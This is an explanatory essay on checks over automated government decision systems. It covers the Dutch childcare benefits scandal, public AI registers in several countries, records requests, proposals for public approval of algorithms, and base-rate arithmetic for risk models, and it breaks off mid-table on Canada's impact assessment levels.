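# Checks on automated government decisions: public oversight, audits and the right to contest

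## Automated government decisions and what a check on them must do

Governments use software to help decide who receives a benefit, whom fraud investigators visit and whom the police watch. An automated decision system is software that makes a government decision about a person, or supplies a score, flag or recommendation to the official who makes it. According to Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, government software more often advises an official than makes the decision itself. Examining such a decision therefore involves looking at both how the software produced its output and what the official did with it.

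### Fixed rules, risk scores and language models

In the oldest systems, programmers code a statute or policy manual as fixed rules, and the same facts always produce the same result. Australia's Robodebt scheme worked this way, calculating welfare debts by spreading a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. Anyone who has the code can read the rule, so disputes tend to be about whether the rule is lawful and whether the programmer translated it correctly.

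To produce a statistical risk score, analysts fit a model to files that officials have already judged. The software then scores each new file by how closely it resembles the files that turned out badly. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes one such model, Smart Check, which scored welfare applicants on 15 characteristics. A high score reflects this resemblance and is not evidence that the applicant did anything wrong.

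Language models generate text from patterns in very large bodies of writing. An agency could have one read a claimant's file and draft the caseworker's recommendation or the decision letter. Such a model has no short list of weighted factors for an outsider to inspect, and a small change in wording can change its output. North Carolina has begun to plan for AI in benefits offices. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's *Statewide AI Strategic Roadmap* of July 2026 recommends disclosure to applicants and leaves the final determination to a person. The roadmap covers AI in general, so it would presumably apply to software that drafts recommendations for caseworkers.

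### The Dutch childcare benefits case

In 2005 the Dutch parliament created an allowance that covers part of what parents spend on registered childcare. The state pays it in advance, based on parents' estimates of the coming year's costs, and calculates the actual entitlement later, so some parents were bound to owe money back. Parliament gave the scheme to the Tax and Customs Administration, which had more experience collecting money than paying it out.

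The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, gives the fullest account of what followed in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021). The statute provided that a parent whose allowance was revised "shall owe the entire amount of the recovery". The tax authority took this to mean that a parent who could not document the hours used, or the share of the cost that parents must pay themselves, had to return the whole year's allowance, which in some cases came to about €30,000. Demands could reach back five years. The State Advocate, the government's own lawyer, had advised in 2009 that officials should assess each case individually, but the authority kept to its strict reading.

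Risk profiling determined whose papers received this scrutiny. The Venice Commission dates the computer system to 2011, while Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) dates the adoption of the "risk classification model" to 2013. The authority developed the model by comparing past applications that officials had classed as correct with ones they had classed as incorrect. The model contained several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points, and the software added up the points for every new application or renewal. Low-scoring applications were approved automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to an official for manual review, and the authority suspended those parents' payments at once. The official could label a parent a fraudster but received no information about why the score was high.

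One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship scored higher because of it. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to believe, since answering "no" raised the score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority had already concluded in July 2020 that the processing was discriminatory and broke European data protection law.

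A second rule, a fixed one, made the consequences worse. If a parent whom officials had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. Amnesty found that the authority used the €3,000 threshold solely to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. The authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself out of the money it recovered, so it had a reason to recover as much as possible whether or not the accusations were right. Families fell into debt, lost their homes and split up. Heikkila, in Politico, described a mother, Leysner, whose ordeal lasted nine years and whose son sometimes went to school with a hole in his shoe.

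The usual figure is about 35,000 parents wrongly accused; the Pulitzer Center's article gives "nearly 35,000", most of them migrants or children of migrants. According to the parliamentary inquiry's figures, relayed by the Venice Commission, the authority deemed some 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence between 2012 and 2019. It had no justification in 94 percent of cases, which works out at roughly 23,500 to 33,000 people. "No justification" means that officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence, or had never told the parents the grounds. Some of those parents may have done something wrong, but nobody can tell from the files.

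Amnesty is careful not to attribute every harm to the model, and officials also profiled people by hand. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. A special anti-fraud team assumed that 80 percent of the recipients it looked at were "bad", but it found no fraud in its best-known investigation, of a childminding agency. The model operated under a harsh statute and an even harsher interpretation of it, during a political panic about fraud. A criminal scheme involving other benefits had set off that panic in 2013.

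### Why nobody stopped it

The Netherlands had complaint procedures, an ombudsman, administrative courts and a parliament with a constitutional right to information. Their failures were of different kinds.

Parents who complained reached a call centre, where from 2013 staff apparently had internal instructions not to help them. Many parents asked which document was missing and got no answer. Objections took far too long.

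Some parents sued and won in the district courts. The tax authority appealed, and the highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, overturned those rulings. Dutch administrative law has a general provision that the adverse consequences of an order must not be disproportionate to its purpose. The court held that this provision did not apply, because the childcare statute left the tax authority no discretion. The authority also appears to have kept its general instructions out of the case files that judges saw.

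The National Ombudsman published a critical report on the treatment of 232 families in August 2017, but an ombudsman cannot enforce findings, and the tax authority did not actively offer those families compensation. In the same year the authority's chief legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote an internal memo about serious problems in the system. Parliament did not receive the full text until December 2020. Members of parliament had known since September 2014 that repayments were high, yet only a few pursued the matter. Interviewees told the Venice Commission that coalition discipline was to blame, since majorities were thin and parties treated criticism from their own members as disloyalty. Ministers withheld internal documents, saying these contained officials' personal opinions.

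Lawyers, journalists and a few persistent MPs eventually forced a change. On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed itself and held that the authority could and must weigh the consequences for each parent. Parliament had not changed the relevant provision, but the judges now interpreted it differently, explaining that the large number of similar cases had made the financial damage apparent to them. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and on 15 January 2021 the government resigned.

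In its press release on the case, the Venice Commission (2021) called the failings serious and systemic but concluded that the mechanisms of the rule of law did eventually work. That verdict is generous, because the courts took most of a decade and the repair is still unfinished. In September 2026 Palmen, then the state secretary responsible for compensation, warned that the end-2027 target would be missed without faster work, because one foundation was settling about 300 claims a month and needed to settle 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). EenVandaag reported in *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) that a promised reassessment of the files of children taken into care is not going ahead for now. A Hague court ruling published on 25 November 2026 held the state liable for harm to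 the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) have put questions about the ruling to the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

The newspaper NRC found that the finance ministry had also wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, and the ministry replied that no sound conclusion was possible without reassessing every file, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). When an agency labels tens of thousands of people without recording its reasons, it takes a great deal of work to find out later whom it wronged.

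### What changes when software replaces officials

The most obvious effect of automation is that it repeats errors. A careless caseworker harms the people in one caseload, while a mistake in a central system affects everyone whose case it processes. Michigan, for example, falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Any central instruction can multiply an error, although software does so faster and in a form that fewer people can read. The Venice Commission compares the Dutch case with one in Norway, where the welfare agency misapplied European law for years through incorrect circulars. The agency wrongly reclaimed benefits from many people, some of whom went to prison. Prosecutors and courts, including the Supreme Court, had largely relied on its reading of the law.

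Software also moves policy-making out of public view. In many legal systems an agency must publish a rule change, and often invite comment first, but it may do neither when it changes the weight of a risk factor, even though the effect on people can be the same. The American law professor Danielle Citron raised this problem in "Technological Due Process" (2008). Due process requires the state to give people notice and a fair chance to answer before it takes something from them. As Abiri (2026) recounts in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Citron argued that automation upsets the traditional safeguards, and that decisions and rules made through code need safeguards designed for them.

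Ryan Calo and Citron extended the argument in 2021. According to Abiri's summary, they listed four things that agencies lose when they automate badly: due process, because people cannot see how the agency determined their eligibility or chose a sanction; reasons, because the output comes without an explanation; participation, because successive versions of a model replace public rule-making; and court review, because the record is too thin for a judge to examine. Their conclusion concerns legitimacy as much as accuracy. Citizens accept the authority of agencies partly because of these procedures, so an agency that drops them weakens its claim to be obeyed.

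Automation also reduces officials' discretion. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) relates this to an old dilemma in welfare offices, courts and police departments, where officials must treat everyone alike by following rules but also respond to each person's circumstances. Nobody has found an objectively right balance between the two. Automating a decision puts the rules first, and code cannot adapt to a case its designers did not foresee. The Dutch reviewers formally had discretion, but they were given high scores without explanation, and their superiors wanted money back.

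Automated government decisions can threaten four liberties: due process, privacy, equal treatment and freedom from arbitrary power. Risk scoring affects privacy because it uses personal data, and a flag can lead to demands for bank records or an unannounced home visit. Equal treatment suffers when a factor such as citizenship raises a score. Freedom from arbitrary power means that the state should not be able to ruin someone through a decision that it cannot justify and that nobody can make it reconsider.

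### The case for automation

None of this shows that governments should go back to having officials decide unaided. Green, who doubts that officials can reliably catch a system's mistakes, still cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. Officials' discretion leaves room for prejudice, mood and favouritism, so voters have good reasons to want it limited. Agencies also want to save money and time, and faster decisions matter to claimants waiting for a payment.

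Amsterdam has direct evidence of the mistakes human caseworkers make. According to a city official's figures, more than half of the investigations into welfare applications found no wrongdoing. While building its model, the city also measured which groups its caseworkers wrongly flagged, a comparison that agencies rarely make. The Pulitzer Center's article reports that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, whereas the first version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch nationals and men.

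The city could learn this because it had gathered the data to train and test a model. The Venice Commission similarly says that discrimination invisible in single decisions can show up when thousands of them are examined together, so automation is also an occasion to review past practice. This is an advantage only where somebody outside the agency can examine those decisions too. Green adds that the tools agencies use in welfare, policing and criminal justice have often had high error rates, however well algorithms can perform in a good study. The fair comparison is between a particular system and the particular officials whose work it would change.

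### What counts as a check

A check is a power, held by someone outside an agency's chain of command, to learn about, delay, change or stop what the agency does. Even a thorough internal ethics review is not a check, because the agency's head can overrule it. Busuioc uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which an agency is accountable to an outside forum when it must give the forum information, must explain and justify what it did, and may face consequences if the explanation is poor.

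In the Dutch case, these three elements were split among different bodies. The ombudsman had information and could demand explanations but could not impose consequences. The Council of State had considerable power to impose them but accepted the agency's reading of the law. Parliament could bring down a cabinet but lacked the documents. A designer who counts the bodies with some say over a system will therefore overestimate how well it is controlled. At least one body has to hold all three elements, or be able to pass a case quickly to another that supplies the missing one.

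It also matters who can start a check. A superior within an agency can enforce the agency's duties, but a person affected by its decisions can only invoke a right. Gaikwad and colleagues, who interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and read 49 governance documents from 19 states, found a duty without a matching right in North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework. The framework directs that an agency "shall provide notice to those who may be impacted by its use" of AI, but it disclaims any enforceable right. If an agency sends no notice, its managers may object, but the framework gives the person affected no basis for going to court.

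Duties of this kind are also easy to withdraw. In the United States, a 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to give people notice and a way to opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept the inventories of AI systems.

Gaikwad and colleagues propose four questions for any rule, plan or policy on government AI:

- Which people does the system affect?
- Which harms does anyone keep track of?
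- Where can someone take a complaint?
- Who has the power to put things right?

An instrument that covers only the first two questions provides what they call procedural visibility, which means the state knows which systems it runs, who is responsible for them and how they were reviewed. Covering the last two adds public contestability, which means an affected person can learn that a system was used, challenge the result and have it corrected. A government can have a good deal of procedural visibility with almost no public contestability. Applicants for public assistance in North Carolina have a general right of appeal through a county hearing, a state hearing and the courts, but a person who does not know that software was involved has little reason to question the software on appeal.

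The questions deliberately test what exists on paper, because Gaikwad and colleagues want to judge policies before anyone can observe their results. The Dutch childcare scheme would have failed outright on harm, because the authority had to account for the money it recovered but not for the parents it wrongly accused. It would have passed on complaint and correction, because there was an objection procedure and, above it, courts with full authority to correct decisions. For a system already in use, a reviewer should also ask how often people have used these procedures, how long they took, and how often the agency had to change anything.

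These questions concern people already affected by a decision. Whether the public has a say over the system itself is a separate question, usually assessed with the ladder of participation that Sherry Arnstein, an American planning official, published in 1969. The bottom two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, let people hear and be heard, but with no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. On the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, the public has some or all of the decision-making power. Most efforts to involve the public in AI are on the informing and consultation rungs, according to the research that Gaikwad and colleagues review. By the definition above, consultation becomes a check only when the people consulted can delay, change or stop something.

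## Finding out which systems the government runs

People cannot challenge a system they don't know about, so governments that regulate their own software often start with a register, a published list of the automated systems they use. They must decide which systems to include, what each entry contains, which public bodies must report, and what happens to those that don't. The United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain have made different choices on all of these.

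### What goes into a register

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, sets the rules. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires each agency to inventory its AI every year, but its definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Robodebt used such a rule, so an American agency could have left it out of its inventory.

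The Dutch national register is broader. It includes the Smart Check welfare model, which the Municipality of Amsterdam lists as *Researchworthiness*, and a tool that tests advisory reports against business rules. Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central departments must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly, whatever technique it uses. Fixed rules caused much of the harm in Australia and the Netherlands, so the American exclusion of them looks like a mistake.

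Government inventories also differ in the details they record. American agencies report a system's stage of development, whether they built or bought it, and whether it involves personal information they hold, according to FEDmanager's *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases*. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) complain that the descriptions are typically one sentence long. Canadian entries add the main users, the data sources, the vendor and the intended results. Amsterdam's entry runs to several pages and covers the city's reasons for using the model, the points at which staff intervene and its impact assessments. British records have a short plain-language section and a longer technical one.

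In the United States, every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must report its AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify some listed uses on a separate form, but they must still report each high-impact use individually. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that the inventories also omit any AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting unit set up in 2025.

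OMB's memorandum sets no penalty for a missing or incomplete inventory. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the fiscal year 2022 inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. Two had listed uses they later decided were not AI.

The memorandum sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or other significant effects on rights or safety. An agency must test such a system, assess its impact and monitor it, and must stop using it if it does not comply. But the agency itself decides which systems are high-impact, and its own Chief AI Officer can waive the requirements after a written risk assessment. The agency must report any waiver to OMB and publish a summary.

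Agencies have used this latitude. Around the April 2026 compliance deadline, several agencies edited their inventories and some removed the high-impact label, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then ruled that they were not. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the riskier category, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting reoffending, but only one called it high-impact. According to Sanders and Schneier, the Department of Veterans Affairs is developing software to listen to crisis-line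 calls and assess the caller's risk of suicide, and it does not class this software as high-impact.

Some of the relabelling may be right, but agencies decide for themselves whether to apply the label, and they have a reason to avoid it because the scheme's only serious consequence depends on it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making at all. That would be the better test, because an official who reads a score alongside a file can nearly always say that the score was not the principal basis.

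### How the American rules changed

In December 2020, an executive order from President Trump required agencies to inventory their AI and publish the results. Congress later wrote this requirement into law. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) added duties towards the people affected. According to *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, agencies had to tell people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, give them timely human review and a way to appeal, and let those who preferred a human decision opt out.

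In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union led a coalition that asked the new administration to keep these safeguards. The ACLU (2025) pointed out that the notice duty covered cases such as the denial of benefits, and that published information lets watchdogs, researchers and journalists follow how the government uses AI to make decisions. OMB issued a replacement memorandum a month later. It kept the inventories and human oversight, and it kept human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Notice and a choice about taking part remain only for pilot programmes, which should offer them "when possible".

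The inventories probably survived in part because Congress had required them, whereas the notice duty existed only in a memorandum that the next administration could replace. Gaikwad and colleagues compared federal, European and Canadian rules and drew a similar lesson, that an executive can create and revoke remedies quickly, while a legislature takes longer to create remedies that last.

Changes since then have concerned other matters. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to set up a process for reporting language-model outputs that breach the administration's neutrality principles, but the process is for agency users, not for people affected by a decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the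 high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that a month later the Small Business Administration's inspector general called on that agency to classify its high-impact uses better. Dickey's *AI by any other name* explains that an order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" but leaves legal definitions unchanged, so anyone searching for federal systems may now need both terms.

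The number of AI uses that agencies listed rose from 710 in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024, FedScoop reports, and to 3,611 in 2025. These totals are a poor measure of how much AI the government uses. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the latest increase. A spokeswoman attributed the rise to broader reporting and said there was no major change in actual use. About 9 percent of the 2025 entries describe systems that agencies had already retired. Agencies also differed on whether to list statistical programming languages as separate uses.

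A longer list can still lack information about the systems that matter most. Agencies labelled 445 of the uses listed for 2025 as high-impact. The entries for more than 85 percent of those already in operation lacked some of the required information on risk, which includes testing, monitoring and appeals.

### What Canada's entries leave out

Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies. They tallied the fixed fields, such as users and vendors, then read the free-text descriptions using a framework that separates the software from the bureaucratic process around it and from the judgement of staff. The first author drafted codes for recurring themes, and the other three helped revise them. The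 team also recorded what was missing, such as when the description of a working system did not mention error. They did not measure how consistently separate coders would have applied the scheme, so the tallies are more reliable than the interpretation.

About 86 percent of the systems are for government employees to use, but they can still affect the public. Border staff, for example, use SSAName3 to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry has almost nothing on how officers review a flag, so a traveller cannot tell from it whether a match is one hint among several or triggers compulsory screening.

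Staff who use software for medical adjudication or security screening need to know when to distrust it, yet the entries also rarely explain how they are trained to do this. Agencies are fairly candid about the uncertainty of pilots, which they describe as tests or explorations, but they tend to present established systems as accurate and reliable, and many entries mention no limitations. For example, one tool verifies identity documents for social insurance numbers. Poor images and new kinds of forgery cause mistakes in this task, but the only qualification Das and colleagues found was "when certain criteria are met".

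They also looked for Chinook, the widely criticized software that the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications. No entry has that name, though the department may have listed it under another. Impact assessments do not fill the gap. A federal directive has required them for automated decision systems since 2019, but only 4 percent of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment, according to a count that Das and colleagues cite.

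The study concludes that the register offers "visibility without contestability". This is a fair description of the entries, but the study covers only documents. A department that wrote nothing about training may still train its staff well, though nobody outside can tell whether it does.

### Visibility first in North Carolina

A government can end up in this position because lists are much easier to create than rights. Gaikwad and colleagues traced how this happened in North Carolina. They interviewed five members of the state's AI Leadership Council before it released its roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also analyzed 49 documents, 31 from North Carolina and one report from each of 18 other states. They used language models to suggest codes for the documents and checked every code they kept. They determined the legal force of each provision themselves, as of 8 September 2026.

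By that date the state had binding requirements for inventories, monitoring and agency oversight teams, and the notice duty, which affected people cannot enforce. All the AI-specific measures that would help someone challenge or correct a decision were still recommendations. The roadmap proposes a public feedback mechanism by December 2026, disclosure of AI use in benefits cases by March 2027, and staff people can escalate concerns to by December 2027.

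The interviews help to explain the order. A governor can tell agencies to compile lists, and an existing office can do the work. An enforceable complaint procedure needs legislation, new staff and money, and the council could only advise. "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates," one member said.

There is a reasonable case for starting with inventories, since a right to complain is of little use against systems people don't know about. Gaikwad and colleagues worry that the inventories and the roadmap may win public trust, and that legislators may then treat the matter as settled and never create the right to complain. They call this risk "legitimacy before protection" and say they have not shown it happening.

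The roadmap's dates can help show whether the state is working in stages or putting the matter off. If it is working in stages, the feedback mechanism due in December 2026 should identify the office that receives concerns and what that office can do about them. The March 2027 disclosure should reach claimants and link to an appeal, and the legislature should move matching bills in 2027. If the state is putting the matter off, officials will restate the commitments as each date arrives. It would be worrying if officials cited the roadmap or its dashboards as evidence that people are already protected, or as a reason to wait. This test covers only what officials do and say. Learning whether trust rises before protection does would also require a survey of residents, and the study interviewed none.

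### Objections to publishing

Registers take staff time, and one North Carolina council member said the people meant to carry out the state's commitments were overwhelmed. Much of the work is worth doing anyway, because an agency needs to know which systems it runs, and the Canadian government expects its register to reduce duplication between departments. Agencies can also spend less effort on minor tools. The American inventory has 70 entries for translation, most of which presumably need only a line or two, while a system that scores people needs a full account.

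A more serious worry is that people who learn how a fraud model works will change their answers to avoid being flagged. Applicants could do this with facts that only they know. But Amsterdam's entry lists the kinds of data Smart Check used, such as housing, assets and earlier benefits, without giving the weight of each, and the city could find some of that data in its own records. Secrecy also makes discrimination harder to challenge. If Dutch parents had known that lacking citizenship raised their risk scores, they could have complained of discrimination years earlier.

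Security justifies leaving out some details, and perhaps some whole systems, but it is a weaker reason for exempting entire agencies, as the United States does. Canada lists its border-screening tool, with the number of data banks, but does not disclose the matching method. The government could record systems that must stay secret in a confidential register open to a court or a legislative committee.

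Vendors may also claim trade secrets, and contractors were involved in 72 percent of the deployed systems for which American agencies gave details about development. An affected person first needs to know the system's purpose and which office is responsible for it, and neither is a trade secret. An agency has the most leverage to get other details disclosed before it signs the contract, when it can make disclosure a condition. Even without the vendor's code, the agency can run test cases through the system and publish the results. OMB's memorandum already requires agencies to use such methods when they lack access to the code or data, but it doesn't require them to publish what they find.

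### What records requests add

Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders demand documents that officials wrote for their own use, which can be far more revealing than the register entries that agencies write for publication. In Britain the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a request to obtain an internal fairness analysis from the Department for Work and Pensions. The department had examined a model that selects which claims to check for fraud when people apply for advances of universal credit, the main working-age benefit. It found that the model wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others, which a register would not show unless its designers required such findings.

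Records requests work best when the requester already knows what to ask for, and a register can help with that. The Justice Department's 2023 inventory listed the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service that can recognise faces, but the 2024 inventory did not. Anyone who compares the two can name a product, an agency and a year in a request. Without such a lead, the search is harder. Das and colleagues describe earlier research, some of it based on records requests, in which fragmented documentation made government algorithms difficult to trace.

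A request for records also fails if the agency kept none. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advises American agencies that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. An output may count as one if, for example, the agency relied on it in making a decision or circulated it. Officials may destroy some of the resulting records as soon as they no longer need them. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that AI use for "personal convenience" falls outside the retention rules.

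A caseworker might have a language model summarise a claimant's file, read the summary and close the window without saving it. If the summary shaped the decision, the agency should probably have kept it, but the agency judges whether it did, and the claimant may never learn that the summary existed. Requiring agencies to keep every AI output that an official reads before deciding a person's case would remove the doubt. France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 opens the algorithms behind automated administrative decisions to records requests and, as Sanders and Schneier note, obliges the government to notify the people affected.

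### Testing a register entry

The four questions above suit a whole policy. For a single entry, a more practical test is to read it as someone who has just lost a benefit and wants to start a challenge. That person needs to know:

- whether the agency was using the system on cases like theirs at the time
- which data went into it, so that they can look for errors
- what officials did with the output
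- how often the system flagged people wrongly
- where to object, by what deadline, and who can change the result

Amsterdam's Smart Check entry covers the first items on this list well. It gives the pilot's dates, April to July 2023, and describes how one employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third made the decision. It mentions 15 data points but names only six broad kinds of data, so an applicant could check only some of the inputs.

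According to the Smart Check entry, the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, but the entry gives no error rates or pilot results. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, two years after the system's end date, but left in a promise to decide after the pilot whether the new method is better. The entry lists a general email address, where an applicant could ask whether Smart Check had flagged them, but it doesn't explain how to contest the result.

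## Deciding whether a system should be adopted

A register mostly describes systems an agency already runs. By then the agency has paid for the software and reorganised its staff around it, so stopping is expensive. Outsiders have more influence if they can examine a system before the agency adopts it. Canada requires a written assessment at that point and the European Union soon will, but neither makes adoption depend on the public's approval, as Ben Green's 2022 proposal would.

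### Green's two stages

Many governments let an agency use an algorithm as long as an official oversees each result. Green objects that the agency never has to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision, or that the official can catch its mistakes. Under Green's proposal, an agency must justify in writing any plan to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. The public, or a body answerable to it, must approve the plan before the agency can use the algorithm.

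The justification begins with red lines, uses that would be unacceptable however well the software worked, such as Green's examples of facial recognition and predictive policing. If the plan crosses no red line, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs. Comparing a declared income with tax records needs very little, while deciding whether a child may stay with a family needs a great deal. In the child's case, officials must balance conflicting goals in circumstances that nobody could list in advance. Green would allow machine learning for pure predictions but not for decisions that balance a prediction against other considerations.

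The agency must also show that the algorithm is trustworthy. Green judges this by the quality of the evidence for the algorithm rather than by whether staff trust it, because staff often distrust accurate predictions and rely on bad ones. Tests on the actual task should show that the algorithm predicts accurately and fairly, and the outcome it predicts must be something the agency can measure. The source code, training data and development process should be open to examination. The Dutch childcare model would have had difficulty meeting these requirements, because it could at best reproduce officials' past judgements.

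Software can do most of the decision-making if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. If neither condition holds, people should decide alone. If only one holds, people should still decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

Any plan that combines software with officials needs further evidence, because an accurate model can still make its users' decisions worse. Developers would first test the algorithm with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then repeat the test with the practitioners who would use it at work. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if both rounds suggested that decisions improve and that people can oversee it as the plan expects. It would also have to say how it will keep monitoring, for instance by recording when staff override the algorithm and checking those overrides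 for racial disparities. None of the policies Green surveyed required such tests before deployment.

For the second stage, Green suggests that a city council vote on the agency's report after a public meeting, as some American councils already do for surveillance technology. State and federal agencies would use notice and comment, the US procedure for making regulations, in which the agency publishes its proposal, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them. The council vote is a much stronger check because the council can refuse, whereas under notice and comment the agency still makes the decision, and opponents have to persuade a court that it ignored their comments.

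### Objections to public approval

Review takes time and may keep claimants waiting for the faster service that the software would bring. The proposal limits these delays by covering only high-stakes uses, and a legislature could set a deadline for each stage. Updates are harder to handle because an agency that retrains a model every few months cannot hold a public vote each time. Reviewers would have to approve a range of routine changes in advance and define what counts as a new system. Even so, a year-long review in the Netherlands would have been a small burden compared with the harm to parents, whom the state is still compensating almost six years after the government resigned.

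Organised interests may also capture the process. Vendors and agencies can pay people to attend meetings and write long comments, while most benefit claimants cannot spare the time. A published justification helps a little, because one capable critic can test its evidence on behalf of everyone else, but it does not make the participants representative.

Majorities can be badly informed, and even well-informed ones can be hostile. During the Dutch panic over benefit fraud in 2013, a public vote might well have approved the childcare risk model. Part of Green's answer is to set red lines before any vote. But if a legislature elected by the same majority draws those lines, they offer little protection. I would not rely on public approval to protect an unpopular group's rights, which need a court that can overrule the vote.

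The last objection is that the scheme requires agencies to justify an algorithm but not their existing human practice, so an agency could reject a flawed model and keep caseworkers who make worse mistakes. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still change its current practice, and that other rules already constrain officials' discretion. A better reply is that showing an algorithm improves decisions requires measuring the decisions people make now. The written justification should therefore include the same error figures for current staff as for the algorithm. Amsterdam produced such figures for its caseworkers.

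### How many people a model flags

A reviewer can start by calculating what share of the applications a system flags would contain serious errors. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications, 3 percent of which contain serious errors, and its model catches 70 percent of those but wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. The model would flag 2,150 applications, of which 210, or about 10 percent, would contain serious errors.

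Of the 10,000 applications, 300 have serious errors, and the model flags 210 of them. It also flags 1,940, or 20 percent, of the other 9,700. Only about 10 percent of the 2,150 flags are right, and the model misses 90 serious errors. An official who hears that the model "catches 70 percent of errors" could easily assume, wrongly, that a flagged applicant is probably at fault.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all applications that contain serious errors. The table keeps the model's two rates fixed and changes only that share.

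| Applications with serious errors | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 1,980 | 3% |
| 3% | 210 | 1,940 | 10% |
| 10% | 700 | 1,800 | 28% |
| 30% | 2,100 | 1,400 | 60% |

Most of this model's flags are right only when the base rate exceeds about 22 percent. At a base rate of 3 percent, the agency would have to cut its rate of wrongful flags from 20 percent to about 2 percent for most flags to be right. A model that performed well in a district with many errors can therefore do badly when an agency extends it to the whole country.

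The model still finds more than three times as many serious errors as random selection, which would turn up about 65 in 2,150 applications. Whether that justifies 1,940 wrongful flags depends on what happens to flagged applicants. A phone call to confirm a figure is a small burden. Suspending payments, as the Dutch authority did, would leave 1,940 households without money to find 210 errors, some of them presumably honest mistakes.

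The agency also has to know the base rate, meaning the share of all applications that contain errors. It often won't, because its records cover the applications that officials chose to investigate, which are likely to contain more errors than the rest. Checking a random sample of all applications would give a usable figure. Without such a figure, the agency cannot show that the system is proportionate.

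### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian departments assess a planned system with an online questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Questions about the system's effects on people and about its data account for nearly two-thirds of the risk points.

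The risk points add up to a raw score. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, it deducts 15 percent from its raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system falls into. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets duties for each level.

| Level and score | Expert review | Public notice | Final decision | Approval to operate |
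|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, 0–25% | None | None | Software may decide | None |
| II, 26–50% | One expert | Plain-language notice | Software may decide | None |
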